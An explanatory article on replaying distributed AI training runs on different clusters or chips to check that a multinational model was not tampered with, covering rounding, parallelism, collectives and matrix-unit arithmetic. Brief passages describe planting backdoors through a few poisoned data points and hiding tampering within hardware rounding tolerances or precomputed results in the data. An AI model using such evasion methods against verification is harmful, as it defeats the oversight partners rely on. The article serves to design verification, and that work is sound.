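# Replaying a distributed training run on a different cluster or another maker's chips

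## What replaying a training run means and what it needs

Replaying a training run means repeating all or part of it from the same starting state, with the same data and code, and comparing the results. Engineers do this to track down bugs, and auditors can use it to check whether a finished AI model came out of the process its makers describe. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how they were produced.

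The check matters most to people who rely on a model but did not run the machines that trained it. Joint projects between states put most of their members in that position. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced such a project with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had already made an economic argument for joint projects, which is that training takes one huge, concentrated outlay of computing that mid-sized countries can hardly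 afford alone, while the cost of using a model grows with the number of users and each country can carry its own share.

Suppose several states train a model together on one cluster, in one country, and each gets a copy of the weights and the records of the run. Later, one state suspects that somebody with access to the cluster added documents to the training data, changed a line of code, or edited the weights halfway through. Designers of such projects do plan for bad faith among partners. In case the United States tries to take over the project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes data-centre kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can use, and would split the encrypted weights among those members. These measures address an open seizure, but they would do nothing about a quiet change to the training data.

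Repeating the computation is attractive as evidence because training is arithmetic. The agreed data and code should lead to one result, and the member state can compute it without trusting whoever ran the cluster. A replay also covers every training example, while tests on the finished model can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor.

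Treaty proposals contain the same idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a data-centre operator reports enough about a piece of work for a mutually trusted data centre to run it again and confirm that the results match. This is awkward between rivals, because the code and weights are secrets that the trusted site must not leak. A member state in a joint project presumably has a right to see both, but it may lack a suitable cluster. It does not want to use the original one, since anyone who tampered with the run may still control it, and its own hardware will rarely be identical. Abecassis and colleagues list the German supercomputer JUPITER, with 24,000 GPUs (the usual AI chips), alongside planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. A run that was divided among 100,000 chips cannot be divided in quite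 the same way among 24,000, and the member state may also have bought its chips from a different maker.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. For example, the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a small language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that outsiders could check it. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In most steps, the cluster processed 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 4.7 million tokens.

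A step begins with the forward pass, in which the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, at every position in every passage. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, in which every output number is a sum of products. The loss then measures how wrong the predictions were. It is essentially the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

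In the backward pass, the GPUs work through the same calculations in reverse, using the chain rule to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Each GPU does this only for its own share of the passages, so the cluster has to combine the results. For each of Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights, an ordinary step averages the gradients from 288 small batches of four passages.

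Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. Open-1B uses a common one, AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of its gradient g and one of g squared:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. (The full rule also corrects m and v for having started at zero, and shrinks most weights slightly at every step.) Each update depends on m and v as well as the weights, so a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run at one point, has to include these optimizer averages for anyone to resume or replay the run from there. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

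A training step is thus a function. Write s for the full state of the run, meaning the weights, the optimizer's averages and the place reached in the data, and b for the batch of passages. Then

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, bₜ)

and the whole run is F applied 80,957 times, with each result feeding the next application. A checker who has a recorded state can apply F once and compare the outcome with the next recorded state. This is a step replay, and it makes it possible to check a long run in pieces.

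Any replay needs the exact order of the training data, the random seeds (the numbers that fix every random choice), the code with its settings, and checkpoints that include the optimizer state. The member state has to examine these inputs as well as use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one trick, which is to encode precomputed results in the data so that the code loads them instead of doing the calculation. A replay that used the same code and data without examining them would load the same precomputed results.

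### Rounding, and why grouping changes a sum

On paper, F has exactly one value for given inputs. On real chips it can have several, because of the way chips store numbers. A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that supplies the digits:

x = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.fraction

The bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. A fixed number of bits can express only a limited set of numbers, so the chip rounds nearly every result to a nearby number that the format can hold. Fewer bits save memory and speed up the arithmetic, so AI training has moved from 32-bit numbers towards 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the bit layouts of the wider formats below, and *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 4-bit one. The number of fraction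 bits determines the values in the last column.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1 version) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

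BF16 has the range of FP32 with far fewer digits. FP4 has only fifteen distinct values, from −6 to 6, and is usable for training only with additional techniques such as scaling. In the MXFP4 format, each block of 32 FP4 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. One run usually mixes several formats. Open-1B, for instance, stores its weights in BF16 and its optimizer averages in FP32, and does much of its multiplication in 8-bit integers. Chips also tend to multiply in a narrow format and add up the products in a wider one, typically FP32.

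Rounding would be harmless for a replay if it always came out the same. For a single addition, it does: under a given rounding rule,

computed(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ)

where δ is a small error, no larger in size than half the gap in the table. But δ depends on the particular a and b. Add a long list of numbers in another order and the intermediate totals change, and so do the roundings.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Badash and colleagues give an example with the FP16 numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds the result back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. The two orders give different results even though the chip performs every operation correctly.

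Reordering changes most sums less dramatically. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues added up lists of random 64-bit numbers before and after shuffling them. With 100 numbers the totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and with a million by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. These differences are tiny because 64-bit numbers are very closely spaced. The gaps between neighboring numbers in FP32, the format in which Open-1B's cluster adds its gradients, are more than 500 million times wider.

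A reduction is a calculation that combines many numbers into one, and the reduction order is the order and grouping of its additions. Training uses reductions in every matrix multiplication, in the loss, and when combining gradients across GPUs. So a replay that changes the reduction order anywhere can end a step with slightly different weights, which the next step then uses as input.

### Deterministic, layout-invariant and hardware-invariant

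People often use "deterministic" and "reproducible" for different properties, and for the member state the difference determines whether a replay can work at all. Rhyner and colleagues distinguish three such properties.

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time it runs with the same hardware, software and layout. The layout is how the work is divided among chips and within each chip. Even repeated runs on one processor can differ. Shanmugavelu and colleagues computed one sum ten times on an ordinary processor, with several threads adding in no set order, and got five different totals, which agreed to fifteen digits. When they forced the threads to add in sequence, all ten totals were identical.

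A layout-invariant computation has the stronger property of giving the same bits when the number of chips or the way work is divided among them changes. A hardware-invariant computation gives the same bits on chips of different types or makers.

| Property | What may change without changing the bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nothing but the time of the run | Holds: Rhyner and colleagues repeated a training run on two GPUs and got identical bits |
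| Layout-invariant | The number of chips and the division of work | Fails: the same run on four GPUs, with ordinary software, gave a different training loss |
| Hardware-invariant | The type or maker of chip | Fails: Badash and colleagues computed one four-term sum on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100 |

The sum in the last row was 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001, and the correct answer is 0.002. Both chips come from the same company, but their matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers, handle the additions differently.

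Narrow formats such as MXFP4 make training cheaper but harder to repeat elsewhere. Rhyner and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions before any training and found that moving from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of them under MXFP4 as under BF16.

Most machine-learning frameworks offer a "deterministic mode", but Donaghy and colleagues stress that it covers only repeats on the same machine in the same environment. The mode therefore helps the operator of the original cluster a good deal but does little for a member state with different chips.

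### What a replay might aim at

The strictest aim is a bitwise match after every step. The member state starts from a recorded training state, replays the step, and counts any difference as a mismatch. No one has to decide how large a difference is too large, and comparing two short fingerprints of the full training state is enough. If every step matches, and each starts exactly where the previous one ended, the replays together cover the run, even if different people checked different steps. Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B for this kind of audit. The standard is very hard to meet, because a replay on a different cluster will match only if the computation is layout-invariant and hardware-invariant, or if the checker can reproduce the original roundings.

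A looser aim is to end up with nearly the same weights after a segment of the run. The member state starts from a checkpoint, trains for some number of steps on its own machines, and accepts the result if

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ε

where w′ stands for its own weights, w for the recorded ones, and ε for the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Ordinary training software will do for this. Someone has to choose ε, though, and it has to be wide enough for honest rounding and too narrow for a useful piece of tampering. Badash and colleagues are wary of arguments that hardware differences are small enough to ignore, because a dishonest operator could hide a harmful change among them.

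The member state could also follow the recipe from the beginning and require only that the final model behave similarly, with a similar loss and similar test scores. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that published recipes already allow this for anyone with enough computing power. But it takes a whole second run, and it is poor evidence for a state that suspects tampering, because a model with a backdoor can score the same as a clean one on any test that lacks the trigger.

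Researchers disagree about which of these aims a checker can reach on different hardware, and about which is enough. Some would change the original run's arithmetic so that other machines can match it bit for bit. Others would leave the run as it is and imitate the original chips, accept a close result, or replay only on a cluster of the same kind. A member state that wants the arithmetic changed has to ask before training starts.

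## How the layout of a cluster changes the result

Engineers can divide a training run among thousands of GPUs in many ways, such as by splitting the passages in a batch, the layers of the model or the individual matrices. They choose mainly for speed and memory. Most of these choices cut a long sum into pieces. Each GPU adds up its piece, and the cluster combines the subtotals. A member state with fewer GPUs has to cut the sums in other places, so it gets different subtotals and roundings.

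Both clusters must first have the same numbers to add. If training software deals out passages GPU by GPU, changing the number of GPUs can change which passages share a batch. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that produces identical batches for any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays the same. Rhyner and colleagues add that the two runs also need the same masks (which hide some tokens from others) and the same divisor for the loss. Software can settle all of this in advance, but getting the sums to match is harder.

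### Which sums each form of parallelism splits

In data parallelism, every GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The gradient for each weight is a sum over the whole batch, so each copy computes part of that sum. A GPU rarely has enough memory to process its whole share at once, so it usually splits the share into micro-batches and adds the gradient of each to a running total. Open-1B used 288 micro-batches on 48 GPUs, or six per GPU. On 24 GPUs, each would process twelve, and the cluster would combine 24 running totals of twelve terms instead of 48 totals of six.

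Tensor parallelism divides single matrix multiplications. Multiplying a matrix X of inputs by a matrix W of weights gives an output O, in which each number is a sum over an inner index k:

O[m, n] = Σₖ X[m, k] · W[k, n]

Engineers can cut W by columns or by rows, and only the row cut breaks this sum, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain. A GPU that takes some of the columns of W computes the matching columns of O alone, and every sum over k stays whole. A GPU that takes some of the rows has only part of the range of k, so the GPUs have to add their results:

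O = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + …

with one term for each GPU. Language models usually alternate the two cuts, because a matrix cut by columns produces its output already divided in the way that a matrix cut by rows needs its input. Every layer therefore contains sums whose grouping depends on the number of GPUs.

The column cut is safe only in the forward pass. The backward pass also needs the gradient with respect to the inputs X. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum over n, the index that the column cut divides. So each training step requires the GPUs to add partial results for both kinds of matrix.

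Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the same competition mathematics problems with its matrices spread over 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. The outputs differed across all four settings, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B varied by more than 4% from this change alone. Rhyner and colleagues also changed the degree of tensor parallelism, the number of GPUs that share each matrix, when they moved their run from two GPUs to four.

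With very narrow number formats, the way a matrix is split across GPUs can change the values being added as well as their order. MXFP4, for example, groups numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale. Rhyner and colleagues point out that if each GPU forms these blocks from its own piece of the matrix, changing the split can put a number into a different block with a different scale. The number may then round to a different 4-bit value before any addition.

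Context parallelism divides long passages, so that each GPU holds only some of the tokens. This affects attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each token i, attention gives every token j up to that point a score s and takes a weighted average of their value vectors v:

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

Context parallelism splits both the upper and the lower sum. Because exp(s) can be too large for the format to hold, attention software first subtracts the largest score so far from s. Whenever a new block of tokens raises that maximum from m to m′, the software multiplies the sums so far by exp(m − m′), which rounds them again. The result therefore depends on where the blocks begin and the order in which the GPUs process them. The backward pass has more sums of this kind, over earlier tokens for some gradients and over later tokens for others.

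Expert parallelism spreads the many alternative sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model across different GPUs. The model uses only a few experts for each token. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system that ByteDance uses to debug its training runs, describes how the cluster sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, the experts process it, and a last operation combines their outputs. This last operation is a short weighted sum, while the gradient of an expert's weights is a much longer sum over all the tokens that reached that expert from many GPUs. A new layout can change the order of addition in both sums. Rounding can also have abrupt effects, because a small change in a probability may switch a token to entirely different experts, as Zhang and colleagues note.

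Large runs combine several of these forms. The default set-up in NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to training the 550-billion-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, uses 96 servers with eight GPUs each. It splits matrices between two GPUs, spreads the experts over 32 GPUs and divides the layers into 12 groups, so the 768 GPUs hold 768 / (2 × 12) = 32 copies of the model. A member state with half as many GPUs could keep the same splits within each copy, but it would have only 16 copies, each of which would have to process twice as many passages per step.

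### Why pipeline parallelism looks harmless

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into groups called stages. Each stage receives activations (the intermediate numbers that flow through the model) from the stage before it, computes its own layers and sends the result on. The transfer involves no addition, so it causes no rounding. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran Mistral Small 3 on one A100 GPU, then split its layers across two and four. The outputs were bit-identical. Zhang and colleagues also treat the number of stages as irrelevant to the result.

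Both papers are about inference, the use of a finished model, which has only a forward pass. But training contains sums that can depend on the pipeline, such as the gradient sum over micro-batches. Pipeline stages can work on different micro-batches at the same time, so a longer pipeline needs more micro-batches to keep every stage busy. Engineers who change the number of stages therefore tend to change the number of micro-batches too, which changes how the gradients are grouped in the sum.

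Gradient clipping is a less obvious case. To prevent sudden jumps, most training runs limit the overall size of the gradient, which the software computes from every weight in the model:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Gradient clipping multiplies every gradient by c/‖g‖ when ‖g‖, the norm of the whole model's gradient, is above a limit c. Each pipeline stage adds up the squared gradients for its own layers, and the cluster then adds the subtotals, so moving one layer to another stage can change the last bits of ‖g‖. The change reaches every weight in the model, but only in steps where clipping takes effect.

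Some models also use one matrix both to turn input tokens into lists of numbers (the embedding) and to turn the final numbers into a score for each possible next token. According to NVIDIA's *Performance Tuning Guide*, the first and last stages of a pipeline handle these two jobs, so each stage computes part of the shared matrix's gradient. Let a be the part from the input end and b the part from the output end. For micro-batches 1 and 2, a pipeline would typically compute (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂). A single GPU that adds each part as it arises would compute ((b₁ + a₁) + b₂) + a₂.

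A member state could avoid these problems by keeping the original micro-batches and summing the norm and the shared gradient in the original groups. That is probably easier than compensating for a change in tensor parallelism, which affects sums in every layer. But the inference result does not automatically apply to training. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its Primus training software, lists pipeline parallelism among the settings that can change the numbers.

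### How GPUs combine their subtotals

A collective is an operation in which many GPUs exchange and combine data. The most important one for gradients is the all-reduce, which sums the values held by all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total. There are several ways to carry it out.

In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends data only to the next GPU in the ring. Each of the n GPUs divides its gradients into n chunks. GPU 1 sends its first chunk to GPU 2, which adds its own numbers and sends the result to GPU 3, and so on. Meanwhile, GPU 2 sends its second chunk and GPU 3 its third, so every connection is in use. The totals are complete after n − 1 steps, and another n − 1 steps distribute them to all the GPUs. Every chunk is summed in order around the ring, but each sum starts at a different GPU. Four GPUs compute ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ for the first chunk and ((g₂ + g₃) + g₄) + g₁ for the second.

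In a tree, the outermost GPUs send their numbers to a parent, which adds its own and sends the result upwards. The root gets the total and sends it back down. In recursive doubling, GPUs swap numbers in pairs and add them, then each pair swaps its subtotal with another pair, then groups of four do the same, and so on. With 1,024 GPUs, this takes ten steps, while a ring takes 1,023 to complete its totals.

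A small example in decimal arithmetic shows why the choice matters. Suppose the GPUs keep only three significant digits, so the numbers they can store from 1000 upwards are 1000, 1010, 1020 and so on. Four GPUs hold contributions of 1000, 4, 4 and 4 to the gradient of one weight. The exact total is 1012, which rounds to 1010.

| Order of addition | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another from GPU 1 (ring) | 1000 + 4 → 1000; 1000 + 4 → 1000; 1000 + 4 → 1000 | 1000 |
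| In pairs (tree or recursive doubling) | 1000 + 4 → 1000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1000 + 8 → 1010 | 1010 |
| One after another from GPU 2 (ring, another chunk) | 4 + 4 = 8; 8 + 4 = 12; 12 + 1000 → 1010 | 1010 |

In the first row, each 4 is added separately to a total of 1000 and is too small to change it. In the other two rows, some of the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total.

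Going from four GPUs to two also changes the result, even if both clusters use a ring. The first GPU adds the contributions 1000 and 4 and rounds the sum to 1000. The second adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. The ring then adds 1000 and 8 and rounds the sum to 1010, whereas the ring of four GPUs gave 1000.

The way gradients are grouped into buckets can also change the result. During the backward pass, a cluster collects gradients in buckets and starts combining each bucket across GPUs once it is full, so that communication overlaps with computation. Rhyner and colleagues note that rebuilding the buckets for a new number of GPUs can change the order of addition. If a weight's gradient moves to another position in its bucket, it may land in another of the ring's chunks, whose chain of additions starts at another GPU. In the table, changing the starting GPU alone changes the result from 1000 to 1010.

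Engineers often leave the choice of algorithm to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, which picks one based on message size, the number of GPUs and the shape of the network. In the tests of *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), the ring was best for large messages and the tree for small ones. *SpCCL* (2026) reports that the ring was faster for both 50 and 512 MiB messages on the supercomputer Perlmutter. A different bucket size or different network delays can therefore change the algorithm even if nobody changes NCCL's settings.

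Specifying the algorithm by name is not quite enough either. NCCL's tree algorithm uses two binary trees, but these become a chain when all the GPUs are in one server, according to *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool for visualizing GPU communication. The same algorithm therefore combines the GPUs' values in one order on a single eight-GPU server and in another on a large cluster. Some algorithms also need special network hardware that a member state may not have. Switching to AMD chips doesn't necessarily change which algorithms are available, though. As of 2020, AMD's library was a port of NCCL with the same core algorithms, according to *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020).

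### Splits inside a chip

Even a single GPU splits its sums into parts. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, small processors that work side by side. A kernel is the program that carries out one operation on the chip. A kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to multiprocessors. For each tile, a multiprocessor works along the inner index k one block at a time and adds the products to a running total. The block size affects how these additions are grouped.

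If a matrix product has few tiles, most multiprocessors are idle. A split-K kernel uses them by also dividing the range of k and adding the partial sums at the end. For a product with 33 tiles, splitting each sum four ways would occupy all 132 multiprocessors of an H100, but an A100 has only 108, so a three-way split would suit it better. The two chips would then group the terms of the same sum differently, even if their matrix units were identical.

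Software libraries choose the tile size and the split from the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the type of chip. In Cankaya's inference tests, adding other texts to a batch, which changes the matrix shapes, generally changed the numbers for the first text, although the content of the other texts never made a difference. The effect disappeared when the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the library then chose the same kernels for every batch size. A member state that changes the micro-batch size to fit its chips' memory may therefore get different kernels even if the chips are identical. A new library version can also change the kernels, and major updates changed the model's internal activations by 1–5% in Cankaya's tests.

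Some software uses autotuning, which means it times several kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest. When two kernels are about equally fast, a small delay can change which one measures faster, so the software may pick different kernels in two runs on the same cluster.

### Chance and layout

Most of this variation is not random, though it can look random from outside. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language models can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off. But when Cankaya repeated inference with the same GPU model, software versions, number format and degree of tensor parallelism, the results were identical to the bit, without any determinism setting switched on. A100s from two cloud providers also produced matching results. In these tests, the order of the sums changed only when someone changed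 the configuration.

The exception was atomic addition, in which many threads add their numbers directly to one place in memory. The hardware ensures that every number is added, but it does not fix the order, which depends on memory delays, the clock speed and even the temperature of the chip. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the total can be 1000 in one run and 1010 in the next on the same GPU.

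Cankaya found atomic additions in only a few inference kernels, which unpack weights stored as integers. Atomic additions are a bigger problem in training, because attention kernels often use them in the backward pass. AMD trained a small version of DeepSeek-V4 twice on its MI355X chips and compared the losses. Two parts of the software prevented a bitwise match, both only in the backward pass, and one was a group of attention kernels that use atomic additions. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide to its TAO software, also warns that atomic additions and autotuning can make gradients differ between runs with the same seed.

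Programmers can usually avoid atomic additions, with some loss of speed. CCCL, NVIDIA's library of basic GPU operations, has three settings for adding up a list. The fastest uses atomic additions and can give a slightly different total each time. The default adds the numbers in a fixed tree and gives the same total every time on the same GPU, but the total may differ on another GPU. The third gives the same total on different NVIDIA GPUs and takes 20–30% longer for large lists.

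A result that depends on layout is a much smaller obstacle for the member state than a random one. If the original cluster used a fixed order of operations, the member state can find that order in good records and try to follow it. If the order depended on which thread arrived first, the usual records do not contain it, and even a second run on the original cluster might not give the same result.

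Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance fix the random seeds, kernels, collective algorithm, network topology and buckets before they compare two runs. If the bits still differ, they treat the difference as a sign of a bug or faulty hardware. They do not compare runs that add numbers in different tree orders, because they regard these as different configurations.

### What the chip makers advise

AMD's deterministic mode for Primus uses only the ring algorithm for collectives and turns off atomic additions in the matrix library, autotuning, and the automatic compilation of new kernels. AMD says that even with these settings, full determinism generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same parallelism layout and the same library versions. Its checklist tells users to keep the degrees of data, tensor, pipeline, context and expert parallelism constant.

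AMD recommends the mode for debugging and validation but advises against it for production runs, where speed matters. Its own example scripts for mixture-of-experts models switch the mode off because it disables kernels that they rely on. The mode also doesn't control some of DeepSeek-V4's own kernels, so users have to turn those off one by one. AMD calls the configuration that did repeat bit for bit "a correctness harness, not a training recipe", and it needs so much memory that it only works for short passages.

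NVIDIA gives similar advice for Megatron, its software for training large models. Its *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils* selects the ring algorithm, disables non-deterministic algorithms in the library that runs the model's layers, and fixes the working memory of the matrix library. It also stops tensor-parallel communication from overlapping with computation, because the overlap relies on non-deterministic collectives. Rhyner and colleagues list the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, the central part of this software, as slowing training by only about 2%. In their comparison, the mode guarantees the same result when the same configuration is rerun, but not after a change in the batch division, the degree of data, tensor or context parallelism, or the hardware. Huawei also offers deterministic collectives for its AI chips, but on its A2 training products the setting is off by default.

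Engineers also fix the tree algorithm for this purpose. In April 2026, a developer of TorchTitan, PyTorch's software for training large models, replaced the ring with the tree so that the software that trains a model would agree bit for bit with the separate software that generates text from it. *Fix batch invariant mode* (wwwjn, 2026) gives the reason for the change as the ring "is not deterministic", which seems to contradict AMD and NVIDIA. The likely explanation is that a ring adds numbers in the same order as long as the messages stay the same size. Changing the message size moves the chunk boundaries, so the chain of additions for the same number can start at a different GPU.

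With an overhead of 2%, a joint project could reasonably insist on a deterministic run from the start, so that nobody could blame a mismatch on random differences. Determinism isn't enough for a member state that has to divide the work differently. Zhou and colleagues offer a partial solution for tensor parallelism, a simulator mode that does the undivided arithmetic whatever the nominal layout. This suits engineers who can rerun both sides of the comparison, but a member state has to match numbers that the original cluster has already computed from divided sums and recorded.

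## How chips from different makers compute the same product differently

A member state could copy the original cluster's layout exactly and still get different weights, because software doesn't control every addition. Software cuts a large matrix product into small blocks and passes them to the chip's matrix unit, whose circuits determine how it groups and rounds the numbers within a block. Cankaya points out that programmers can chain these block operations in different ways but cannot change the order of additions inside one. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) that no software setting can make the matrix units of different chips give the same results. A remedy therefore has to bypass these units, imitate them, or give them only numbers that they can add without rounding.

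### One operation on an A100

Chip makers do not publish the exact arithmetic of their matrix units, so researchers have reconstructed it by testing the chips. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed specially designed inputs to NVIDIA and AMD chips, inferred how the circuits compute, and wrote programs that reproduce the chips' results bit for bit. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) did the same for eleven NVIDIA GPUs.

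A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds a third, which holds the running totals so far. Each number in the output is

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

where c is the running total. With FP16 or BF16 inputs and FP32 output, an A100 handles eight products at a time, in five stages:

1. It multiplies each pair exactly. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, so a product needs at most 22, and the unit keeps them all.
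2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and c.
3. It shifts all nine numbers to that exponent, so that their digits line up as in written addition. The unit has room for two bits before the binary point and 24 after it, and drops any digits further to the right.
4. It adds the nine numbers as integers.
5. It converts the sum to FP32, and again drops the digits that do not fit.

Integer addition is exact, so the order of the terms within a block doesn't affect the result, but the choice of which terms share a block does. If the largest exponent in a block is e, the unit drops the part of each number below 2^(e − 24), even if the large numbers then cancel out. For a sum of 16 products, the A100 runs the stages twice, using the first result as c the second time.

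Even the way a product is factored can change the result. The products 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 are equal, but the A100's matrix unit computes a product's exponent by adding the exponents of its factors. This gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so the unit drops digits one place earlier in the second case. When Khattak and Mikaitis added 2⁻²³, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ to each product, the A100 returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² for the first and 2.25 for the second. A program that replaced the matrix unit with standard additions would not reproduce this difference.

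### How the generations differ

The table compares several chip generations for FP16 inputs and FP32 output. CDNA is AMD's line of data-centre GPU designs. The last column shows the results of applying the published models to the four-term sum from *Hawkeye*, 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, with all four terms in one block.

| Chip | Products per block | Rounding inside the block | Final conversion to FP32 | Four-term sum |
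|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | Keeps 23 fraction bits, drops the rest | Drops extra digits | 0 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | Keeps 24 fraction bits, drops the rest | Drops extra digits | 0 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | Keeps 25 fraction bits, drops the rest | Drops extra digits | 0.00195 |
| MI100 (CDNA 1) | 4 | None, the sum is exact | Rounds to nearest | 0.00200 |
| MI250X (CDNA 2) | 4, in pairs | Rounds every addition to the nearest FP32 number | Rounds to nearest | 0 |
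| MI300X (CDNA 3) | 8 | Keeps 24 fraction bits of each product, then adds c separately | Rounds to nearest | 0 |

65,504 has exponent 15, so the smallest amount an A100 can keep when adding to it is 2^(15 − 24), or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so the A100 drops it, the two large numbers cancel, and the result is 0. The H100 keeps one more bit, which halves the smallest amount to about 0.00098. It truncates each 0.001 to 0.00098, and the result is 0.00195.

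The A100 and the L40S have identical FP16 arithmetic in the models, so the models do not explain why Badash and colleagues got 0.0020 on one chip and 0 on the other. Badash and colleagues also found the same structure in both generations in their own tests. An H100 would return 0.0020, to four decimals, and so would an A100 if the software put the two small terms in a different block from the large ones. The reported difference therefore probably comes from the software or a mix-up of chips. The models do predict a real difference between the A100 and the H100.

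A newer chip doesn't always change the arithmetic. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, the matrix units in the H100, H200 and B200 behave identically for 16-bit inputs, so a member state could replay a BF16 run from H100s on B200s without any difference in how those units compute. It would still have to make the software issue the same operations in the same order.

With FP8, the two chips' results no longer match, because the H100's FP8 unit keeps only 13 fraction bits and the B200's keeps 25. Xie and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the H100 generation's low precision harmed training. DeepSeek's engineers responded by doing part of the addition in the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, and a replay would have to do the same. The H100 can also give two answers for the same FP8 product, depending on which instruction the software uses. One instruction uses the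 FP8 unit, and another converts the numbers to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 unit.

The MI300X and NVIDIA's chips use different versions of E4M3, an FP8 format. The largest value in the MI300X's version is 240, compared with 448 in NVIDIA's, so the MI300X cannot store some of the numbers that an H100 run would use.

The MI300X also has an unusual way of adding the running total. Xie and colleagues give an example with FP16 inputs:

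2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001

where the last term is c. The MI300X returns −0.25. Next to products with exponent 22, the smallest step it can represent in c is 2^(22 − 24), or 0.25, and it rounds down, towards minus infinity. NVIDIA's units drop the small term and return 0. In a simulation with random matrices, the MI300X's errors leaned in the negative direction, whereas rounding towards zero gave symmetrical errors. AMD avoided the problem in the same chip's FP8 instructions. For the other formats, Xie and colleagues advise programmers to set c to zero and add up the totals outside the matrix unit. An operator who follows this advice gets different bits from one who doesn't, on the same chip.

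### How far to trust the models

Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on more than a million random sets of inputs, and their programs matched the hardware every time, except in how invalid results were encoded. Khattak and colleagues found a mistake in the paper's description of the MI300X when their own model disagreed with the chip about once in a million trials. The description gives 31 fraction bits at one stage, but the chip keeps 32. The published code was correct.

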